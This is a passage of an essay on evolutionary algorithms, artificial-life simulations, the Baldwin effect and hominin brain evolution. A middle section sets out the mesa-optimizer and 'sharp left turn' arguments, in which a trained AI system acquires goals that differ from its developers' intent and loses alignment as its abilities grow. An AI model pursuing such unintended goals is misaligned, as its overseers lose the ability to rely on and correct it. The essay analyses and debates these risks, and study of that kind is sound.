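Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this game is unlikely to produce more than these six strategies. To test whether the players had learned anything more general, the researchers trained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three tasks, the players did slightly better than networks that started from scratch or that had learned by exploring. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than networks that started from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters in hundreds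 of millions of games. An arms race can evidently produce elaborate skills that barely help with a closely related task.

### An ecology of 60,000 agents

People designed the rewards in both POET and hide-and-seek. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments without rewards, like Ray's, and with far more agents than earlier experiments of this kind. The largest worlds held over 60,000 agents at once.

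Each world is a square grid of land and water. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Every action uses some water and energy. Energy slowly grows on loose biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes. An agent has to collect enough biomass to make a child, and it drops whatever it is carrying when it dies. Agents can rest, turn, step forward, eat and reproduce, and in some experiments they can attack. Shortages, attacks and old age kill them.

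A neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights controls each agent's actions. It has no memory, so an agent cannot learn during its life. A child has one parent and inherits that parent's weights with a little random noise added to each. The weights change only through this mutation, since there is no crossover or training.

In one run on a 256 by 256 grid, the agents could sense only their own condition and the resources in their own square. Those that started on land died of thirst within 5,000 steps. Those in the water multiplied, but some wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died. Their deaths gradually moved biomass from the water to the land, where the surviving population could not use it, and the last agent died at about step 185,000. This niche construction was disastrous for the population, but it also left a large store of food for any agent that could walk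 inland and return.

Agents with a compass showing which of four directions they were facing evolved a behaviour that Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They count mining as having appeared when the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran four populations of each kind in every size of world, for up to 2 million steps.

| Grid | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
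|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With a compass, mining appeared in all of these runs from the 256 by 256 grid upward, though a set of 16 runs at that size produced it only 15 times. The shape of the land also mattered. On 512 by 512 grids, agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. The researchers suggest that an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no rule that simple works beside a channel or around a lake.

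In a further 192 runs, populations on the 128 by 128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512 by 512 grid, and mining appeared about six times as readily in the larger world. Starting with more agents in a world of the same size made little difference, because populations soon settled at a similar size, set by the available resources. Some networks that often failed on the 256 by 256 grid, because they were too simple or took too long to evolve, survived and mined reliably on the larger one. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that something harmful early on is less likely to wipe out a larger population.

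Bejjani and colleagues also compared four worlds of 512 by 512 with 64 worlds of 128 by 128, which have the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining was still less reliable in the small worlds, and they conclude that a large world does not behave like many small ones. But part of the advantage may be that a large world gives mining more chances to evolve. A 512 by 512 world has the area of sixteen small ones. If each small world had an even chance of producing miners, at least one of the sixteen would do so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. In a single large world, the descendants of those miners could spread to the rest of the area.

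In an all-water world, populations of agents that could see a 7 by 7 patch around them averaged about 63,000 on the largest grid, compared with 23,000 for blind agents. The sighted agents moved less and ate more. On the 512 by 512 grid, they attacked a third as often as blind agents but made twice as many kills per attack.

No one specified any of these behaviours as a goal, so the study is good evidence that useful behaviour can evolve without a score. But the behaviours are very far from general intelligence. An agent without memory can only react to what it senses at the moment, and a rule such as "walk inland while you have plenty of water, and walk back when you are short" would be enough for mining. In the compass run that Bejjani and colleagues describe most fully, mining began at around step 150,000, and the population then stayed largely stable until the run ended at step 2 million.

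### Why novelty stops

One explanation, which Miikkulainen and Forrest favour, is scale, and the mining results give it some support. But half the populations with a compass mined even on the smallest grid, so a larger world made mining more reliable for them but wasn't necessary for it. Nobody has come close to testing whether nature's scale would be enough. In one of the largest runs, the agents' networks performed about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, counting two per weight at each step. Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animals is 10⁴¹, about 2 × 10²⁵ times as many.

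Simply running longer looks less promising. The original POET had stopped producing new solvable courses well before its runs ended. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated environment. They consider the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded" and think that obstacle courses run out of possibilities in a way that life on Earth has not. The improved POET's results support this explanation, because it kept producing new solvable courses for at least three times as long with more varied ground, although it also differed from the original in other ways. Baker and colleagues similarly hope that others will add to their simulated physics.

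Encodings may also be too restrictive. POET's walkers and Bejjani's agents had fixed body and network designs, so neither could become structurally more complex however long they evolved. Wang and colleagues propose evolving the body along with the course. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, report open-ended growth of complexity in a simulation of predators and prey, and attribute it to genetic operations that work the same way however complex the organism is. For complexity to grow, selection must also favor it. Tierra's programs were free to grow, but the most successful ones often shrank because shorter programs copied themselves faster.

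Stanley and colleagues suspect that researchers have missed a principle. In their view, the usual account of selection, competition and adaptation is good for analysing evolution but doesn't explain how to write a program that keeps producing new things. They think the principle could be simple, since the process that produced the brain may be much easier to describe than the brain itself. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) takes up a related idea, that open-endedness itself evolves rather than being present from the start, as organisms acquire mechanisms such as language that make further evolution possible.

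The case for a missing principle rests mostly on decades of failed attempts, which are weak evidence because they were all so small. But it would be just as premature to conclude that only scale is missing. Walsman says "we don't know yet" what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, or whether that depends on the size of the world or on its design.

### Major transitions in software

Miikkulainen and Forrest found in 2021 that no evolutionary algorithm had produced a major transition unaided. Programs have moved to new levels of organization only when people built those levels. In one project, researchers evolved networks that made virtual creatures run, turn and hit. They then used these networks as modules for evolving pursuit, evasion and attack, and used those behaviors as modules for evolving a choice between fighting and fleeing. Evolution produced the behaviors within each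 level, but the researchers decided when to start a new level and what its parts would be.

Tierra's cooperative groups perhaps came closest to an unaided transition, because their members could no longer reproduce alone. But the members were nearly identical and did not take on different roles, and the groups had no lasting protection against cheats.

Nobody seems to have tested the finding directly in 2025 or 2026, and the recent work gives no reason to drop it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* still calls open-ended evolution in artificial systems a fundamental challenge. In Bejjani's worlds, every agent has its own network and reproduces by itself, and the rules do not let agents merge into a larger individual. *TerraLingua* studies populations of agents that run on language models and have no set objectives. If such agents formed a new kind of individual,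 evolution alone would not explain it, because the models learned from text by people who already had language and culture, which Miikkulainen and Forrest count as the latest major transition.

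## Evolution, lifetime learning and culture as models of machine training

The agents in Bejjani's worlds learn nothing during their lives, so they can pass on only their inborn networks. People also pass on knowledge and skills, through culture. A Finnish child inherits a brain that can learn any language, then learns Finnish in a few years from people who also learned it from others. Natural selection produced the child's brain, learning within a life adjusted it, and culture supplied the language. Human abilities depend on all three processes, so anyone who compares machine training with evolution needs to say which of them the training resembles.

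### How learning can guide evolution

What an animal learns does not change the genes it passes on, but in 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning still affects evolution. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, and selection can then gradually make parts of the behaviour inborn. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) used a deliberately extreme simulation to show how strong this Baldwin effect could be.

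Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting them is useful. Getting 19 connections right is worth no more than getting none right. A separate gene controls each connection. A 1 makes the right setting inborn, a 0 makes the wrong one inborn, and a ? leaves the setting to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings for its ?s until it finds the useful network or dies.

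Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and analysed it. There are 1,000 organisms, and each can make up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, about half of all genes are ?s, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. An organism that makes g guesses has a fitness of

1 + 19 × (1000 − g)/1000

so fitness runs from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to about 20 for one that succeeds at once. Parents are drawn according to fitness, and crossover mixes their genes. There is no mutation. The formula gives these averages for organisms without any 0s:

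| Number of ?s | Chance of success per guess | Average guesses made | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 985 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 639 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 20.0 |

Without learning, every organism has a fitness of 1 unless all 20 genes are right, so selection can't favor organisms that are partly right. Learning lets those organisms do better, and replacing a learnable gene (?) with a correct fixed one (1) helps them further.

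In Belew's runs, about two organisms in each early generation found the useful network. They had little effect at first, because they usually mated with organisms that had 0s, and their offspring inherited some of the 0s. Once two successful organisms happened to mate, their descendants spread quickly. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s were gone after about 20 generations, or 20,000 organisms. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

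Belew's population settled at about 70 per cent 1s and 30 per cent ?s and had hardly changed after 500 generations. An organism with five ?s is only 3 per cent fitter than one with six, because the one with six needs only a few more guesses.

Learning in the simulation reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of trials. A single generation can make a million guesses, about as many as there are combinations. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is still a great saving because a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. They have to assume that an organism can recognize the right network when it finds it, and they concede that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no gradual path. In Avida, simpler functions already earned rewards on the way to EQU, so learning might have added little.

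### Adding cooperation and culture

Houghton replaced learning with cooperation. In this version, 1,024 agents whose genes were all either 1 or 0 formed random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average agent started with six 1s. That number rose quickly to 16, enough for 97 per cent of groups to succeed, and then more slowly to nearly 20. Agents with different parts of the solution could therefore benefit before any one agent had the whole solution.

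Belew added a simple form of culture to the original simulation. Organisms that found the useful network gave their offspring a better chance of guessing correctly. The population improved sooner, but it levelled off at about 80 per cent ?s and 20 per cent 1s, roughly the reverse of the result without culture. When guessing is easier, a ? reduces an organism's fitness less, so selection against ?s is weaker.

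Having more ?s helped when Belew changed the right answer every 25 generations. The population with culture adapted to the first change but not to the second, because it involved a connection that had already become inborn. A population with both culture and mutation coped best.

If human evolution worked in a similar way, culture would have favoured brains that learn well over brains with more inborn knowledge. But culture in Belew's model is a single number that makes guessing easier. It contains no ideas, so one generation cannot build on what the last one discovered, as people have done in mathematics and medicine.

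### Three ways to map evolution onto machine learning

Writers on AI disagree about whether training a model is more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares training to natural selection and the trained network to a brain. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence; Byrnes, 2021) compares training to lifetime learning, so the genome corresponds to the program code and the engineers who write it take the place of natural selection. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) also treats training as lifetime learning but finds a kind of evolution in research, where papers and software carry successful designs from one generation of models to the next.

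| Mapping | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of lifetime learning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Gradient descent | Whatever the trained network learns while it runs | An inner learner that nobody designed, possibly with its own goals |
| Training as lifetime learning | Engineers writing code | Training | A learning method that people understand, in a system that keeps learning while in use |
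| Research and development as evolution | Researchers copying and varying what works | Training | Improvement from one model to the next, perhaps faster if programs search for new designs |

Byrnes argues that automated search is best for programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand. One example is a program that recognizes trucks in photographs, which has to handle countless shapes and colours. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them directly. Engineers also learned from birds how to build aircraft without running anything like evolution.

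Hannun thinks intelligence is too complex to design by hand. Life has been evolving for about a billion times as long as a child takes to become remarkably intelligent, so he suggests that researchers put more computation into evolution. He also proposes letting the fitness function, the encoding and the method of reproduction evolve. But he acknowledges that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that human design usually did better. The record up to 2021 supported Byrnes's view of how learning algorithms are developed.

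Today's language models partly fit each of the first two mappings. People wrote the training program, as Byrnes expected. But gradient descent determined the finished network's inner workings, which people only partly understand. The network can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be said to learn while running, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Later models trained in broadly the same way are much more capable, so the mapping of training to evolution deserves more weight than he gave it.

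### Goals that differ from what was selected

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process a base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). They worry that the network's goal may differ from the one used in training.

Suppose a program learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always green. "Go to the exit" and "go to something green" earn the same score, so the training results cannot show which goal the program has learned. In a new maze with a red exit and a green wall, a program with the second goal goes to the wall and may find its way there skilfully.

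Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a real example. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive fitness. Plants do not pursue goals, but brains do, and human brains pursue things such as food, sex and comfort. In the past, pursuing these goals usually led to more descendants. People who use contraception knowingly have sex without producing descendants. Byrnes (2025) remarks in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that if people cared explicitly about their genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

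Strong selection by one criterion can therefore produce a planner that pursues something else. But contraception is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who cared about it. They could not have learned the concept from their surroundings either, so the goal would have had to be inborn and pass through the genomic bottleneck. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so training could give them goals that refer to human wishes, though this is not guaranteed.

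Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also objects that ancient and modern humans are like separate training runs with different data, because each person learns their goals afresh from birth. The maze program, by contrast, learned in one setting and then failed in another. On Pope's view, contraception is therefore not an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment.

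Pope is right about the difference, but it gives only limited reassurance. Mowshowitz points out in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if goals depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details should expect the goals to change too.

Byrnes raises a similar worry without relying on evolution. He imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wrote their learning algorithm and gave them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, so that they would have many descendants. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have the drives, but they have used their knowledge to create situations that Ev never considered. In this story, Ev corresponds to the engineers who write the code, and training corresponds to lifetime learning, so the problem remains even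 if training is not comparable to evolution. Byrnes acknowledges that the story leaves out supervision, since developers can watch their systems and retrain them, while Ev was away for 100,000 years.

### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that AI systems will at some point start working very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He called this a "sharp left turn". He also predicted that their alignment, the match between their goals and what their developers intended, would not carry over.

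Human history is the main precedent. People reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering, and they invented condoms instead of using their new ability to reason to have as many children as possible.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, gives a reason why abilities might carry over better than goals. False beliefs tend to get corrected because plans based on them fail, as when a rocket explodes because its engineers were wrong about how fuel burns. Wanting fewer children than natural selection would favour doesn't make people's plans fail, so that goal isn't corrected in the same way.

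The opposing argument is that goals should carry over more easily, because knowing what you want is usually simpler than knowing how to get it. Byrnes notes that a person can be firmly against making a super-plague without having any idea how to make one. An AI system that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions that nobody had thought of during its training. The argument is strong if the system has learned the intended goal, but one could not tell from the maze program's test scores whether it had.

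### Pope's objection

Pope mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will jump. He argues that the jump in human abilities had a particular cause, which AI development does not share.

If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. According to Pope, when an animal of another species dies, everything it has learned is lost, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Human culture lets each generation start with some of what the last one knew. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

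This calculation treats one brain update as worth about as much as one generation of natural selection. If selection gained 600 bits per generation, the upper limit calculated earlier for humans, and each update gained only one bit, culture would be about 200 times as fast as selection. Both estimates of the speedup are little more than guesses, but either would make human progress look sudden on an evolutionary timescale. The explanation also doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain. Byrnes, who disagrees with Pope about much else, also thinks people 100,000 years ago were basically as intelligent as people today.

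To recreate the relationship between human evolution and lifetime learning, AI developers would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. In practice, they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, but Pope says the inner process in one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

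Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation spent on earlier ones. The waste is small because each run is so much larger than the last. If each model uses five times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest, so reusing all of that computation would be like making the newest run 25 per cent larger.

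Pope still thinks that AI could advance very quickly in two other ways. AI systems could do AI research, or they could gather new data to train themselves, for example by running biology experiments. He expects both to produce a smaller jump than culture did and to allow more testing along the way.

### How much of the objection survives

Pope's claim that ordinary training does not repeat the human arrangement stands up well. Ordinary training has no equivalent to a billion steps of learning that are lost before each small change in design. The size of the human jump is therefore a bad basis for predicting the size of a jump in AI.

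His explanation of the human case is less secure. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, so some learning already passed between generations, and natural selection had plenty of time to increase the amount in other species. Byrnes suggested in 2021 that early humans had no reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared. That could explain why culture was slow to start. Language, fire and cooperation may also have mattered, and their effects are hard to separate from those of culture.

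Byrnes later objected that passing ideas on is not enough. People also have to reject the bad ones and build on the rest, or errors will spread as easily as discoveries. He judged in January 2025 that public AI models barely did this. A model could notice and correct a mistake, but the correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers used it in later training. This looks similar to the bottleneck that Pope says AI does not have. No one knows how much removing it would help.

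In mathematics, computers can check formal proofs, so an AI system can sort good ideas from bad ones without human help. Byrnes was more interested in the human ability to judge whether an idea makes sense in fields such as philosophy or military strategy, where no such check exists.

Mowshowitz objects to the words "no evidence". He argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, everyone would take that as a reason to expect something similar from AI. What actually happened must therefore be some evidence too. Pope replies that the way evolution works makes that alternative history almost impossible. In his view, the jump in human abilities was nearly certain whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump, so it should not change anyone's opinion about that tendency.

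The disagreement is partly about a number. Suppose someone initially gives a 30 per cent chance to the idea that learning systems generally make such jumps, and assumes that if they do, humans were certain to make one. Bayes' rule then gives the following results:

| Chance of the human jump if there is no general tendency | Probability of a general tendency, given the human jump |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
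| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

The human case provides no evidence only if we are completely confident in Pope's explanation, as in the last row. Given the doubts about that explanation, confidence somewhat below 100 per cent is more reasonable, and the human jump then counts as weak evidence.

Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble culture. He compares an AI system that improves the training of its successors to people teaching their children. If this led to vastly superhuman AI within a few years, he would consider that a sharp enough left turn. Pope answers that fast progress alone is not a sharp left turn, because Soares also predicted that alignment would break down. That is a fair reading of Soares, but it leaves open whether alignment would hold during fast progress. Pope expects it to, because alignment methods have so far kept working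 as people improved the models. Mowshowitz replies that the methods have been tested only on systems too weak to show the predicted failure.

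## Whether human intelligence was an accident

Pope and Mowshowitz both accept that there was a jump in human abilities, but they disagree about what it implies for AI. People who call the jump an accident may mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others: that nobody intended it, that selection favoured something else and intelligence was a by-product, that it was improbable, or that it was sudden.

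| Sense of "accident" | A case that fits only this sense | Why the other senses don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Wolves evolve longer legs | Selection favoured long legs directly, they lengthened gradually, and the same would probably happen to other wolves that hunt fast prey |
| By-product | A breeder who wants heavy sheep picks parents by their weight as lambs, which is quicker to measure, and adult weight rises too | The breeder wanted and expected heavier adults, and got them gradually |
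| Improbable | A breeder wants a trait that requires ten rare mutations, and all ten turn up over 50 years | The breeder wanted the trait, selected for it at every step and built it up slowly |
| Sudden | A chemist tests a million variants of an enzyme and finds one that works a hundred times as well | The chemist wanted a better enzyme, selected for it, and with so many variants had a good chance of finding one |

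Human intelligence was certainly unintended. How improbable it was depends on the whole history of life, but fossils and models of the human lineage offer some evidence about whether it was a by-product and whether it arose suddenly.

### The case for direct selection

Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of most other tissue, according to figures used in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024). At those rates, a 1.3 kg brain would account for just over a fifth of the energy needed to maintain a 50 kg body. Most explanations of why human brains grew larger therefore start from a benefit that could make up for the extra energy they use.

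On ecological accounts, cleverer individuals got more food in difficult or changeable surroundings. On social accounts, they were better at cooperating with others or outwitting them. Cultural accounts emphasize learning from other people, which is more useful when there is more to learn. Researchers usually test these ideas by comparing species to see whether brain size is correlated with diet, a variable environment, group size or how often animals learn from one another. The cultural account also has some support from archaeology, since stone tools became more complex in the Middle Pleistocene, when several large-brained species were alive. Intelligence may also have attracted mates. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* defends this account but presents it as compatible with many of the others.

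*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains why comparisons between species are weak evidence of causes. Suppose primates that live in larger groups have larger brains. Living in large groups may have favoured larger brains, or brains that grew for another reason may have made larger groups possible. Both might depend on a third factor, or the correlation might be spurious.

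Experiments can separate cause from effect. Researchers have bred guppies for larger brains and found drawbacks as well as benefits. In one test with predators, brain size affected the survival of females but not of males. But brains may have grown larger for different reasons in different lineages, and nobody can rerun human evolution under different conditions.

### How selection on one trait changes another

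The breeder in the table picks sheep by their weight as lambs, yet the adults also become heavier, because many of the same genes affect both weights. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande described this kind of change with an equation. For two traits it reads:

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Here Δz̄₁ and Δz̄₂ are the changes in the two traits' averages over one generation. β₁ measures direct selection on the first trait, which is how much relative fitness rises when that trait increases by one unit and the other stays the same. β₂ is the same measure for the second trait. The genetic variances, G₁₁ and G₂₂, measure how much inherited variation each trait has. The genetic covariance, G₁₂, is positive if genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

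With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the equation gives:

| Direct selection on trait 1 | Direct selection on trait 2 | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the first row, selection acts only on trait 1, and trait 2 changes half as much. In the second row, trait 2 increases even though selection acts against it. An organ that uses a lot of energy could in principle grow this way even if its benefits didn't make up for the energy it used.

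In the usual theory, such links affect the path evolution takes but not where it ends. As long as some heavy lambs grow into light adults, selection can eventually separate the two weights. González-Forero uses a different theory, in which development ties the body so closely to the genotype that a population can evolve only along a particular path. The population can reach the fittest point on that path but not the fittest point overall. If development changes the path, the population ends up somewhere else, even if the fitness of each possible body stays the same.

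### A model of hominin brain growth

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modelled the benefits and drawbacks of hominin brains instead of relying on correlations. Their model could predict only where evolution would end up, but in 2024 González-Forero extended it to include the path evolution takes.

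The simulated population is all female and reproduces without males. Each female has a brain, a supply of mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and other tissue. Her genes determine how she divides her growth energy among these three in each tenth of a year up to age 47. Half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills for getting food, and more skill brings in more energy. She may have to forage alone, forage with a partner, outsmart another individual, or join a partner in outsmarting another pair. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, and her fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles.

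González-Forero varied the mix of challenges, how partners' skills combine and how soon further learning stops helping. In some runs a skilled forager gains little by learning more, while in others she keeps gaining, as she might if her group had a store of knowledge to learn from, although the model does not simulate culture. With suitable settings, the adults evolve roughly the brain and body sizes of *Homo habilis*, *H. ergaster*, *H. erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans. The model matches the earlier *Australopithecus afarensis* less well.

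The model's settings for modern humans are 60 per cent solitary foraging, 30 per cent cooperation and 10 per cent competition between groups, with learning that continues to bring benefits. Adult brains then evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg over roughly 3 million years. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals can start an arms race in brain size, but it doesn't produce a stable human-sized brain because brains use too much energy.

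Only follicles affect fitness directly, so direct selection on brain size, body size and skill is zero. Brain size can change only through its genetic links with follicles. With constants left out, its change at age a is

Σ L(a, j) · β(j)

where β(j) is direct selection on follicles at age j, L(a, j) is the genetic link between brain size at age a and follicles at age j, and the sum runs over all ages j. Early in the human run, genes for a larger brain at 20 went with fewer follicles at 6 but more at 30. The later advantage outweighed the earlier loss, so brains grew. If the links were all zero, brain size would not evolve at all.

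González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the human-sized brain in this model is a spandrel, meaning a by-product of selection on something else. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the term from architecture. A spandrel can still be useful, and the simulated brains help individuals find food.

These brains were not a fluke, even though they evolved as a by-product. When González-Forero drew a million genotypes at random under the human settings, about 96 per cent produced failed organisms that weighed less than 200 grams at the age of 40 and consisted entirely of brain. None of the others reached the brain and body size of a hominin. Selection can reach hominin sizes, but whether it does depends on the ancestor. Under the same settings, an ancestor with a small body led to a population with no brains. If all the challenges were solitary foraging, however,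 large brains evolved from that ancestor too.

### Objections to the by-product result

The result depends heavily on what counts as a by-product. In the model, a larger brain can bring more skill, more food and eventually more follicles. Most people would call that selection for larger brains. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles distinguish direct selection from total selection, which includes such indirect effects. Total selection favoured larger brains when the simulated brains were still small. If the model included sharp teeth that helped their owners eat, those would be by-products too, because only follicles count directly. The redness of blood is a by-product in a stronger sense, because selection favoured a molecule that carries oxygen, and its colour doesn't help it do that.

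The human-sized brains at the end of the run come closer to this stronger sense. By then total selection slightly favoured smaller brains, but no available genetic change could produce them without a greater loss elsewhere. González-Forero suspects this may be partly an artefact, because newborn brain size is fixed in the model.

The model also assumes constant survival, so simulated females cannot use their brains to escape a predator or avoid a poisonous plant. This leaves out one of the main ways selection could have favoured intelligence directly. An earlier study by other researchers assumed that selection acted on brain and body size and that other traits were irrelevant, and it found that selection for larger brains must have driven the increase. Each result partly reflects what the researchers allowed selection to act on. The Konrad Lorenz Institute (KLI), where González-Forero works,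 adds in *New paper* (2025) that confirming the by-product result would at least require comparing this model with others in which selection favours cognition.

The match with seven species is less impressive than it sounds. The model has 26 parameters, half of which have values estimated from real measurements. Researchers chose the three numbers that set the mix of challenges to match adult brain and body sizes, so the model's success at reproducing those sizes is a weak test. Predictions that nobody fitted to the data are more informative, and their record is mixed:

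- The path to modern human brain size roughly follows the fossils, and the simulated humans have a long childhood and an adolescence.
- Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early.
- The brain of *H. habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before it settles, which is unrealistic. The sudden change of settings at the start of the run may be to blame.
- Simulated girls become fertile before their last growth spurt, whereas real girls usually do so after it.

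Some independent evidence points to a genetic link between brains and fertility in both women and men. *Can the male germline offer insight into mammalian brain size expansion?* (2024) suggests another possible link. Some mutations help the stem cells that carry them produce more sperm, so the mutations are more likely to be passed on. Other mutations, found only in humans, increase the number of neurons through a similar increase in cell production. The paper speculates that many mutations behind brain growth began in the cells that make sperm. Such findings make a by-product explanation more plausible, but they do not show how much of the brain's growth it accounts for.

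González-Forero writes that the approach shows why human brain size could have evolved but "has not established why it did". That level of confidence is about right. The model shows that a useful organ that uses a lot of energy can more than double in size without any direct selection on it. Many critics of an earlier by-product theory had thought this unlikely.

### Brain size and intelligence

All this concerns brain size, which is not the same as intelligence. In the model, adult skill is proportional to brain mass, but real hominins fit that rule less closely. Barras (2024) reports in *New Scientist* that small-brained species survived long after large-brained ones appeared. Some of them made stone tools so complex that they probably had language.

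Brain size probably still matters, since larger brains tend to have more neurons, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that artificial neural networks generally improve when developers add more parameters. But selection could also have improved brains' wiring without making them bigger, and skulls preserve little evidence of wiring. Intelligence may therefore have been under direct selection even if brain size was not. Even in González-Forero's model, total selection on skill was still positive at every age when total selection on brain size had turned slightly negative.

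Selection may instead have favoured intelligence directly, because it helped people find food and deal with their neighbours. Even then, the ability to learn algebra would be a by-product, since skill at algebra did not help anyone have more children 100,000 years ago. Much of what makes human intelligence general must have arisen as a by-product, whichever account of brain growth is correct.

### Whether the change was sudden

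Hominin brains tripled in size over 4 million years, from about 450 to 1,350 grams. The average gain was about 6 milligrams per generation, far too little for anyone to notice. But the growth could have come in short bursts between long periods without change. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, most change happens in such bursts, often when a new species splits off.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls covering about 7 million years to find out when brains grew. Later skulls could be larger because each new species started with a larger brain and its brain size then stayed the same, or because brains grew during the time each species existed. To separate these possibilities, the researchers split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's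 difference from that average. They did the same with body mass, because larger species usually have larger brains.

Many fossils have uncertain dates, and experts disagree about which species some belong to. The team therefore ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, classifications and family trees. They counted an effect as real only if it was statistically significant in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

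Within species, brains grew over time relative to body size. Allowing for this growth leaves no further trend from earlier species to later ones, and the remaining differences between species were associated with body mass. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size, which counts against the idea that growth came in bursts as new species formed. Brains also grew faster within later species. The increase was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *H. heidelbergensis* and modern humans, and steepest in Neanderthals.

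*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports acceleration. Its best-fitting model included both acceleration and a steady upward trend, but a model with acceleration alone fitted almost as well.

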